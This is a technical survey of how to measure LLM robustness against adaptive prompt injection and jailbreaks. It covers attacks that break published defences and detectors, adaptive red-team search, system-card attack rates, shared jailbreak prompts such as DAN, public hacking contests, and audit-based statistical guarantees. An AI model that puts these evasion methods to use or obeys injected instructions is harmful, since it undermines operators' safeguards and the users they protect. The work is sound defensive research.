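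| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
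| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. When Nasr and colleagues used the attacks supplied with a public benchmark, as few as 1% got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark. Those rates may be accurate, but only for the benchmark's own attacks.

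The MELON defense runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for actions that occur in both runs, since these probably come from hidden instructions. An automated search for attacks succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about this check, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. Their rates therefore don't show how long an ordinary user would need to break one. Against the detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which most users would not see. Such feedback can shorten a search enormously, as in the earlier example of the 20-bit trigger.

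The table does not rank the defences either, because both the tasks and the attacks differ between rows. The team generally followed each defence's original test procedure and chose the attack they expected to work best against it. On a shared subset of cases, people succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, although the human result pools the efforts of many contestants. Even a strong automated attack can therefore miss failures. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

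### Adaptive search compared with static replay

In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive testing on the same models. In static replay, they sent existing benchmark prompts unchanged. In the adaptive search, a language model called the Challenger wrote new tests, often based on those prompts, and another model judged the replies.

The search uses earlier results to decide which risk category to test next. For each category, the program draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, where f is the number of failures in n tests. It usually picks the category with the highest draw. Categories with many failures tend to get high draws, but a category with few tests can also get the highest draw because its draws vary widely.

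Zhang and colleagues tested seven models this way. On 760 cases from three public benchmarks, every model failed more often under adaptive search than under static replay, but the gap varied. It was 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2. The gap was large for Claude Opus 4.8, which had looked fairly robust on the original prompts, and smaller for Grok 4.3 because it already failed more often on those prompts. On tasks with simulated tools, adaptive search found many failures in every model, while static replay found almost none.

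For some abilities, the adaptive search found less risk than static replay. On tests of instruction following, the average risk score (from 0 to 5) rose from 0.07 under static replay to 1.60 under adaptive search for Claude Opus 4.8, but fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for Kimi K2.6. The two methods did not use matched prompts, so part of this difference may come from which cases each method tested.

An adaptive search keeps returning to weak areas, so its failure rate can be higher even if the new prompts are no more dangerous. In one run of 99 tests, 58 of the 87 tests after the initial survey went to the two weakest categories. Suppose a model fails on 40% of prompts in one category and 2% in each of 11 others. Testing all 12 equally gives a failure rate of 5.2%. If two thirds of the tests go to the weakest category, the rate is 27%, even though the prompts in each category are the same. Zhang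 and colleagues therefore warn that their figures don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

They also measured how much the result depends on the choice of Challenger and judge by running the search against Kimi K2.6 with all 49 combinations of seven Challengers and seven judges. Static replay gave failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge, while the adaptive search gave rates between 8.1% and 77.0%. GPT-5.5 found the most failures as the Challenger, averaging 57.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 12.7%.

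Differences between Challengers accounted for 74% of the variation in these results, and differences between judges for 6%. The remaining 20% came from particular pairings or from chance. These two sources can't be separated because each pairing was run only once. Pairings can matter a lot, since the judge's verdicts influence the later tests. For example, with GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77.0% when Gemini judged.

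More tests would not show which of these figures is right. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the average rate across the judges was 57.7% after 225 cases and 57.8% after 285. Each judge's rate had nearly stopped changing too, but the seven rates were still as much as 49 points apart. A narrow confidence interval around any of them would describe only one combination of attacker, judge and target.

### Developers' figures by number of attempts

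Developers publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards show how often prompt injection succeeds within a given number of attempts. In the table below, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report on its February 2026 card. The remaining figures come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Only rows for the same test are comparable.

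| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | A benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at 1, 78.6% at 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Fixed attacks, 28 scenarios | 0.5% at 1, 5.5% at 15 |
| Opus 5 | Fixed attacks, 28 scenarios | 0.2% at 1, 2.0% at 15 |
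| Opus 5 | Fixed attacks, 37 scenarios | 0.4% at 1, 3.6% at 10, 4.8% at 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks, 37 scenarios | 0.1% at 1, 0.7% at 10, 1.0% at 15 |

Attackers' success rate against Opus 4.5 rises more slowly with each additional attempt, as it does in Best-of-N sampling. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 99% of the time instead of 63%.

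Opus 4.6 had both the best and the worst result in the table, depending on where the attack took place. Its 78.6% rate is probably imprecise, because it equals 11 out of 14 and Anthropic's computer-use test for Opus 5 has 14 scenarios. If Opus 4.6 also faced 14, a two-sided 95% interval would run from about 49% to 95%. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1%, which equals 8 out of 14.

The two results for Opus 5 suggest that the choice of attacks matters. In July, its failure rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% on a set of 1,130 attacks. In September, it was 4.8% on an updated set of 1,804. Gray Swan had collected the attacks in public contests and kept those that worked across many models. By September, Anthropic had also changed the setup so that a filter sent some requests to the older Opus 4.8.

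The newer model did better within each version of the test. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 improved on Opus 5. On the September version, the most robust model from another company had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Comparisons between companies are less certain because Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

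These attacks do not respond to what the model does. For a tougher test, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In the July card, Shade succeeded on 7.0% of attempts against Opus 4.8, and at least once in 23 of the scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded on 0.6% of attempts, and at least once in 13 scenarios. All Shade results here are for models that reason before they answer, without the extra checks that Anthropic adds to many of its products.

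In the September card, Shade broke 27 of the 40 scenarios for Opus 5, twice as many as in July, and 31 for Fable 5.1. It succeeded on 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.3% against Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 was the most robust model on the fixed attacks. Against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded on only 0.3% of attempts and broke 7 scenarios.

The rerouting of requests to Opus 4.8 may explain the rise for Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic does not list among the models that reroute requests, had almost the same result in both cards. If a third of the requests to Opus 5 went to Opus 4.8, the combined rate based on the July figures would be about 2.7%, which matches what Anthropic measured in September. The one-third share is a guess, however, and rerouting alone cannot explain the 9.3% for Fable 5.1, which is higher than the July rate for Opus 4.8.

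The results of the fixed attacks and Shade differ most for Fable 5.1 in coding. Fixed attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases within 15 attempts, so a single attempt succeeded at most that often. Shade's average success rate per attempt was about 30 times higher. The two tests also used different scenarios, but an operator who had seen only the fixed-attack result would have greatly underestimated what Shade could do.

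### Have models become harder to attack?

The most optimistic result in the July card is for web browsing. Anthropic tested 129 browser tasks with attacks by professionals, at 10 attempts per task. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with the company's strongest safeguards on. The Decoder covered the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Opus 5's resistance to these attacks probably came more from the safeguards than from the model. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded on 11 tasks for Opus 5, 81 for Opus 4.8 and 71 for Claude Mythos 5. With them, the counts were zero, one and zero. Opus 5 was much more robust than the other two without safeguards, but the safeguards stopped nearly all attacks even when the model was vulnerable. If the 129 tasks are treated as independent draws, zero successes give an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of such tasks that these attacks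 can break. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give 0.23%, but attempts at the same task are correlated.

Evidence from another group also suggests that simple attacks have become much less effective. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals and had three models check every apparent success. Both targets resisted most attacks, and attacks that only disguised the wording of a request almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts.

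Newer models may keep improving against some kinds of attack while getting worse against others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But in agent tasks where users themselves made malicious requests, tested without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused less often than any other model in the comparison. A claim that a model is harder to attack therefore needs to specify the kind of failure.

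Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real use. Shade practises on the same scenarios it later attacks and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's setup and may be caught after repeated attempts. These differences are a good reason not to read the 31 broken scenarios as a forecast of how many deployed coding agents will be compromised.

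In another respect, the tests may be too easy. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged against the new ones. The browser attacks in the September card likewise came from tests of Opus 4.7. In Jain and colleagues' replay experiment, attacks worked more than five times as often against the model they were developed for as against other models. The gap may be smaller between successive Claude models, which probably share more weaknesses than models from different companies. Still, part of the improvement from one release to the next could come from attacks going out of date.

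The 2025 results on published defences have the opposite limitation. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each target, but many of those targets were small detectors or defences added to older models, so success rates above 90% may not hold for the models of late 2026. Training a new attacker against each release, with the same computing budget and scenarios, would measure progress better, because outdated attacks could not then explain a fall in the success rate.

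## Observations of deployed systems and published reports

Researchers knew how many attempts each attacker made in the experiments above, but that number is usually missing for deployed systems. The evidence there comes from prompts that people post online, public contests and bounties, and developers' published documents about their models. It leaves little doubt that working attack prompts spread and that large groups of attackers find failures, but it is rarely enough to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use.

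### Prompts that people share

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of jailbreak prompts in circulation. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, posted by 803 accounts. Most of the accounts (632) shared a jailbreak prompt only once, but 28 kept revising and posting jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days.

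Many of the prompts were variants of one another, and the team sorted them into 131 clusters by measuring how many edits it would take to turn one text into another. Nine clusters in ten had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters circulated for 42 days and were posted by only two accounts, while the 11 larger clusters lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. The prompts in one of the most widespread clusters told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN ("do anything now") who has no rules. This cluster appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Another cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another to keep it off public sites to avoid detection.

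The team tested five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions and asked every question five times. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the 55 prompts got an answer 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one 99.8% of the time. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On four other models, the best prompt succeeded between 91% and 97% of the time, but one of those models, Dolly, answered 86% of the questions without any jailbreak.

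These results show roughly how well a shared prompt works, but the failure rate in use also depends on how much of a service's traffic the prompt makes up, which they don't measure. A prompt that works 68.5% of the time would double a failure rate of 0.1% if it made up 0.15% of requests. A forum post doesn't show how many people used the prompt. The sample of 55 prompts is also biased in the attacker's favour, because prompts that don't catch on tend to disappear soon after someone posts them.

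The target also changed during the study, so an average over the whole year would not describe either the old version or the new one. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts weakened this protection, raising their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

The models in that study are long out of date, and attacks transferred less between models in later work. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 attacks that online communities shared between January and May 2025 and tried them on nine commercial models. Attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, and psychological manipulation worked better than technical tricks such as disguising the text. Their software prioritized Reddit threads with many comments relative to upvotes,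 so the sample leans towards attacks that people were already discussing.

In a laboratory test reported in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on each of the twelve models. A prompt that worked reliably on one model was more likely to do so on another if both came from the same base model. Copying a working prompt is therefore mainly a danger within one service or one family of models, but anyone who found the 151 prompts could use them reliably against all twelve.

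Logs of real conversations could supply the missing number of failed attempts, because they also record prompts that nobody chose to post. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) used several public collections of such logs. Several of them cannot be used to track how success changes as developers update their models, because the conversations are concentrated in short periods or, in two cases, have no dates. The people in such collections may also differ from a given service's users.

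### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

Contest organisers can count failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, including one in which the model worked as a medical clerk and contestants tried to obtain another patient's records. Across all the jobs, contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every kind of task.

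The success rate per attempt was 3.4%. The organisers report 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which presumably often contained several attempts. The rate was 5.7% when contestants attacked through the chat and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the model read. All these figures come from the same month of attacks, so readers need to know what the organisers counted to interpret an "attack success rate".

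None of the figures is an estimate of how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because the contestants chose to take part and competed for $171,800 in prizes for breaking the models. Some prizes went to the people with the most successes, which gave anyone with a working attack a reason to reuse it on other tasks. One attack template worked on 58% of the tasks for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B. The 62,000 successes are therefore correlated and probably come from a much smaller number of distinct weaknesses.

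The rates of different models are also hard to compare, because a model can look weaker if its attackers have had more time to learn. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest after contestants had been practising on the other models for weeks, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its rate.

The organisers replayed successful attacks on the other models to measure how well they transferred. Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared many weaknesses. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per task broke 20% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. With ten attacks per task, the share approached 100% for most models.

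The number of attacks explains part of the apparent conflict with the limited transfer that Gasmi and colleagues found. Suppose each attack has a 12% chance of working on a new model, as in Jain and colleagues' replay experiment, and the results are independent. Ten attacks would then break 72% of the tasks. The organisers had also used a stricter judge to remove weaker attacks. An operator should therefore expect most individual prompts developed against other models to fail, but at least one prompt in a large collection to succeed.

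A bounty pays people to find failures, usually in one company's product. Anthropic ran its first one-week live bounty for prompt injection on Claude Opus 4.8 and described it in the model's May 2026 system card. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four developers and found no equivalent from OpenAI, Google or Meta. The bounty tested the model without the additional protections in Anthropic's products, so it was a harsher test than attacking the products themselves would be.

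Bounties give testers a reason to report the attacks they find, but someone who could earn more by using or selling an attack has a reason to stay silent. The number of paid reports is therefore a minimum for the number of weaknesses. To calculate a rate, the organiser must also log failed attempts, and the rate applies only to those testers during that bounty. If a developer blocks reported attacks while the bounty is running, later testers face a different system from earlier ones, and pooling their results would hide the change.

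### Six thousand emails without a leak

In a public challenge in 2026, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address, posted it on the forum Hacker News and invited people to make the agent reveal a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about fifteen lines of instructions on protecting the file and ignoring commands in emails. Irarrázaval (2026) reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that 1,600 senders sent 4,000 emails in the first three days, with no leak. Willison (2026) reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that the total later reached 6,000 attempts, still without a leak.

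The zero-failure formula would give a 95% upper bound of 0.05% on the chance that an email extracts the secret, but it assumes that the 6,000 emails were independent draws, and they were not. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and many others tried similar stories about emergencies, audits and lost backups. The agent also kept a memory. Around the 500th email, it noted that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise, which may have affected how it treated every later email.

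The bound changes a good deal with what we count as one test:

| What counts as one independent test | Number of tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Each sender | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Each email before the agent noted the exercise | about 500 | 0.6% |

The second row bounds the share of senders who succeed with at least one email, where senders average about three emails each. The bound doesn't apply to someone who sends a thousand. The third row covers the worst case, in which the agent had become suspicious of everything after the 500th email, so later emails added no information. Even this bound is too optimistic, because it ignores the correlation among the first 500 emails.

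After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping messages that looked like prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. The skipped emails hardly tested the agent. Skipping is a good defence in a contest, but an assistant that ignores suspicious emails might also ignore genuine ones. A certified rate requires the system to stay unchanged, but because of the restarts, the agent was not in the same state for all 6,000 emails.

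More seriously, the senders' emails were not a sample of what a future attacker would send. Most attempts were single messages, and the agent left some unanswered because replies cost money, so attackers got little of the feedback that makes adaptive search effective. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. In Anthropic's tests, automated attacks on the same model succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

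The challenge is still useful evidence that a casual attacker with a well-known trick was unlikely to get the secret out of this agent. At the 2025 contest's rate of 3.4% per attempt, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 200 leaks. The task, the model and the attackers' incentives differed, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the newer model. Willison considers the result a sign that developers' training against prompt injection is working, but he would not deploy an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

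### Zeros in developers' documents

For most models, the developer's own documents are the main public evidence about dangerous behaviour, and they often report zero or near-zero results. Singh audited how eight developers presented such results between January 2025 and August 2026. Singh chose one document per developer, giving priority to the earliest that reported such a result with a count. This rule favours well-documented results, yet only three of the eight developers had a selected claim with a count. Four had a claim without a denominator, and for Mistral AI the search found no suitable document among 50 news posts.

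The three results with a count all come from tests of dangerous abilities, where a safety "failure" means that the model completes the task. The last column below gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, assuming each counted unit is an independent draw.

| Developer and model | Result | What the developer counted | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Runs of one task | 26% |
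| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30 attempts at each of four challenges do not amount to 120 independent passed tests, because attempts at the same challenge tend to have the same result. Counting them as 120 would wrongly lower the bound from 53% to 2.5%. Suppose the model could always solve half of all such challenges and never the other half. It would then score zero on four randomly chosen challenges one time in 16, whether it made one attempt at each or a thousand. The extra attempts provide information only about the four challenges Anthropic chose.

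For a single challenge, 30 independent attempts without success support an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance of success per attempt. With five attempts, the bound is 45%. Google DeepMind varied the number of attempts with the complexity of the challenge, so the 13 zeros for Gemini 2.5 Pro support different bounds. OpenAI's ten runs may well be independent, but they were all on one task, so the 26% bound does not apply to any other.

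Repeated runs of one task are independent only if nothing carries over between them. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage agents cause, gave each run its own random seed and then checked the simulated environment. Five separately seeded copies of the environment received the same sequence of actions. Their database identifiers were identical, and only the timestamps differed. Developers rarely publish such checks.

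Of the four claims without a denominator, only Microsoft's was numerical. Microsoft reported a 0% defect rate on self-harm for Phi-4-Mini, but the selected claim did not include the number of tests. A 0% rate could mean zero failures in 20 tests, which gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, or zero in 20,000, which gives 0.015%. Rounding could also hide a few failures. The other three claims were verbal. Amazon stated that Nova Premier stayed within its safety thresholds, xAI that Grok 4 was below professional level, and Meta that Llama 4 did not enable any plausible catastrophic risk.

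The audit covered only one document per developer, so it can't establish how common missing denominators are. Singh also points out that a number missing from the selected claim may appear elsewhere in the developer's publications. But the result agrees with Kaur's review, in which exact counts were also rare.

Some newer documents use measures that are no easier to convert into a bound. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known prompt injection attacks, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If these scores are shares of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. A score of 0.998 could come from one failure in 500 tests, which gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on the failure rate, or from 100 failures in 50,000, which gives a bound of 0.24%. For the original GPT-5, OpenAI reported that over 400 outside testers spent more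 than 5,000 hours testing it, but hours can't be converted into a number of independent attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the limit on responses, the number of separate searches, the rule for stopping and the result for each request. An automated attack that tries 100 prompts in one search counts as one trial of the whole attack, because each prompt may depend on the last. To find out how often the attack works, testers have to repeat the whole search. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest sending the unchanged request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, since some requests succeed on repetition alone.

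## Guarantees that remain valid against adaptive use

A guarantee that remains valid when users search for failures can't depend on an assumed distribution of inputs. Instead, an auditor can choose at random which conversations to check, a tester can treat a whole attack campaign as one trial, or an engineer can build limits that hold for every input. All of these guarantees are narrower than "the system fails at most 0.1% of the time", and most cost more than running 3,000 automated tests.

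### Auditing a random sample of real traffic

Suppose that after each conversation ends, an operator randomly decides whether to audit it, with a 1% chance of doing so. Users can send anything and respond to everything they see, but they can't influence the random choice. If they cause 299 failures, the chance that the audit misses all of them is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. If the audit finds no failures, the operator can therefore certify with 95% confidence that fewer than 299 occurred. For a million conversations, that is a failure rate below 0.03%.

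The zero-failure formula gives the same figure for 10,000 independent tests, but the audit does not require users' inputs to be independent or to follow any distribution, because all the randomness comes from the auditor. Unlike the density-ratio bound Λp, the audit also needs no limit on how far attackers shift the traffic.

An operator who wants a sample of fixed size can use reservoir sampling. The sample starts with the first k conversations. When conversation number i arrives, it enters the sample with probability k/i and replaces a randomly chosen member. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, proved that this works even against an attacker who sees the whole sample at every step and has unlimited computing power. Let R be a list of sets of conversations, fixed in advance, and |R| the number of sets on it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share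 of the sample that falls in each set is within ε of that set's share of all traffic, provided that

k ≥ 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

If an operator is interested in only one failure set, |R| = 1 and the first logarithm is zero. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 73,800 conversations. With 95% confidence, the failure rate in the sample is within one percentage point of the rate in all traffic, whether the service handled a million conversations or a billion. Human reviewers spending two minutes on each conversation would need about 2,460 hours, so most operators would use an automatic judge and accept its errors.

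An accuracy of 0.1 percentage points would take 7.4 million conversations. The formula requires this many because it covers every possible failure rate, including rates near one half, where samples vary most. When an audit finds no failures, the coin-toss calculation gives a much tighter result.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the proof for coin-toss sampling. The proof compares two running totals, the true number of failures and an estimate that counts every audited failure as 100. When an attacker causes a failure, the true total rises by 1. The estimate rises by 100 with probability 1% and otherwise stays the same, so on average it also rises by 1. The expected change in the gap between the totals is therefore zero, whatever the attacker has learned so far. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and standard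 inequalities limit how far it can drift.

Attackers gain an advantage if the auditor decides what to look for after reading the sample. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev illustrate this with an attacker who submits numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker starts with 0.5, then submits 0.75 if the auditor sampled 0.5 and 0.25 if not, and keeps halving the remaining range. If the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to sample each number, every number in the sample ends up smaller than every number outside it, so the sample median is badly wrong.

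That attack needs an enormous range of possible values, because each step halves the interval. If the list of sets is limited, a moderately larger sample restores the guarantee. About 212,000 conversations are enough for 1,000 kinds of failure listed in advance, and 350,000 are enough for a million. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that for some lists the sample has to grow with ln|R|. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) replaces the count of sets with the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adaptive opponent can force on the best possible learner. An auditor who notices a new kind of failure while reading can avoid the problem by estimating its frequency from conversations sampled afterwards.

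The audit still requires complete logs, a correct judge and coin tosses that nobody can predict. It measures only past traffic, so a clean audit yesterday puts no limit on today's failures. Someone may have found a working prompt overnight. If an attacker needs only one success, a 1% audit has a 99% chance of missing it.

### Checking the results at any time

Operators will want to act on audit results as they arrive, but ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid when used this way. If a system fails exactly 0.1% of the time, a tester who requires 2,995 straight passes to certify it as "below 0.1%" has a 5% chance of wrongly certifying it. A tester who instead runs 4,742 tests and allows one failure has the same 5% chance. But a tester who tries the first rule and falls back on the second after a failure has a 7.6% chance. Each further extension raises the chance of error, and a tester who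 keeps extending will eventually certify the system.

A *confidence sequence* solves this problem by giving an interval after each observation, with a probability of at least 95% that all the intervals are correct. The guarantee still holds if the operator checks after every conversation and stops at any moment, for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives methods for constructing these sequences, and *Confidence Horizons* (2026) reviews the theory.

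*Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) explains that most constructions combine a martingale with an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each test passing, at odds that are fair if the failure rate is 0.1%. If that is the true rate and the gambler can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. So if the gambler reaches $20 at any point, the operator can reject a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence.

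A gambler who stakes everything on each test reaches $20 after 2,995 passes, the same number the ordinary certificate requires, but loses everything if a single test fails. Staking half the money each time lets the gambler continue after a failure, but reaching $20 then takes 5,987 passes, plus about 1,385 more for each failure.

The tests don't have to be independent. If every test has at least a 0.1% chance of failing, given everything that happened before, the gambler can't expect to profit. But reaching $20 is evidence only against a failure rate that stayed at 0.1% or above throughout the testing. The rate could be zero during testing and jump to 50% afterwards, for example if an attacker waits for the certificate.

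Howard and colleagues bound a more useful quantity, the average chance of failure over all the tests so far, and allow that chance to change from one test to the next. After 3,000 tests without a failure, one of their formulas gives an upper limit of about 0.5%, compared with 0.12% for an ordinary two-sided interval. Another of their methods gives intervals at most twice as wide as ordinary ones over a huge range of sample sizes, but the ordinary intervals in that comparison use a normal approximation, which is unsuitable when no test fails.

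The same methods allow an auditor to concentrate on suspicious conversations. Howard and colleagues consider experiments in which the outcomes are fixed and only a coin toss decides which one the experimenter sees. The odds can change from toss to toss, as long as the experimenter knows them and they stay well away from zero. An auditor could therefore read a random half of the conversations that a filter flags and a random 1% of the rest, counting each failure found as 2 in the first group and 100 in the second. Because each toss comes after the conversation, the martingale argument also covers attackers who react to earlier audits. If attackers learn to avoid the filter, their conversations fall into the 1% group, where the estimate is least precise.

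### The attack campaign as the unit of testing

To learn what future attackers could achieve, testers have to attack the system themselves. Each campaign then counts as one trial, however much its attempts depend on one another. Suppose an operator hires 60 independent teams and gives each of them the same goal and 100 hours. If every team fails, the zero-failure formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

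This is a 95% upper bound on the probability that another campaign of that kind succeeds. A team may study the replies, write attack programs and send a million prompts during its 100 hours without affecting the calculation, because the calculation assumes independence only between teams.

The phrase "of that kind" contains the remaining assumptions. The teams must be a random sample of the attackers the operator worries about, but professional testers may not resemble criminals or bored teenagers. The claim is also specific to the goal, the budget and the version of the system.

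The bound is expensive for what it provides. Hiring 60 teams at $20,000 each costs $1.2 million, yet the chance that at least one of 60 more such campaigns would succeed could still be as high as 95%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% per campaign would take 2,995 teams and cost about $60 million. Automated attackers are cheaper, but then the bound applies only to campaigns by that program.

Teams that have read the same papers and use the same tools tend to fail together, which weakens the evidence even if the teams never talk to each other. Suppose the 60 teams come from 12 training courses, five from each, and the correlation ρ between teams from the same course is 0.5. The design effect is 3, the effective sample size is 20, and the bound rises to roughly 14%. If teams from the same course always had the same result, there would be only 12 independent trials and the bound would be 22%. The operator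 can't estimate ρ from this test, because every team failed.

Knowledge that attackers share after the test is a bigger problem. If 60 real teams pool their notes, they resemble one campaign of 6,000 hours, and the operator has never tested a campaign longer than 100 hours. Once one team publishes a working prompt, the 4.9% figure no longer applies to anyone who copies it.

### Measuring security by effort

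An operator with results from 100-hour campaigns may want to know what an attacker could do in 1,000 hours. For questions like this, *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) suggests measuring the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. Reliability engineers measure the time until a system's next failure, but time is a poor measure for security because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Effort can include money, working hours, skill and practice on another copy of the system. It can also be spent in an instant, as when someone offers an employee a bribe.

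Their security function R(e) is the probability that a system withstands an effort e. The simplest version assumes that each further hour of attack carries the same risk, whoever spends it and whatever came before:

R(e) = exp(−λe).

If the risk per hour of attack were constant, sixty campaigns of 100 hours would be equivalent to one of 6,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues call this assumption very naive. They reason that attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the risk per hour should fall as those ideas run out, but that attackers also learn about the system, which should raise the risk. The two effects might roughly cancel, but the paper leaves this to experiment.

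The choice makes an enormous difference beyond the tested budget. All three rows below start from the same result, 60 failed campaigns of 100 hours:

| Risk of a breach per further hour | 95% bound, 100-hour campaign | 95% bound, 1,000-hour campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of the effort spent | 4.9% | 15% |
| Stays constant | 4.9% | 39% |
| Rises in proportion to the effort spent | 4.9% | 99% |

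In attack experiments on language models, the chance of success per attempt fell with Best-of-N sampling, but memory helped the attackers in Jain and colleagues' experiment. An operator should therefore not extrapolate far beyond the budget the teams had.

*Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes students who attacked a distributed computer system, and proposes that attackers go through a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. Successes should be rare in the learning phase. If so, a test whose budget runs out during that phase would make almost any system look secure.

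*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) tested the constant-risk assumption on data from real intrusions and found that other models fitted better. The risk of a first intrusion fell the longer a computer had gone without one, but later intrusions on the same computer tended to come faster. The study measured calendar time, so its results reflect how often people attacked as well as how well the computers resisted.

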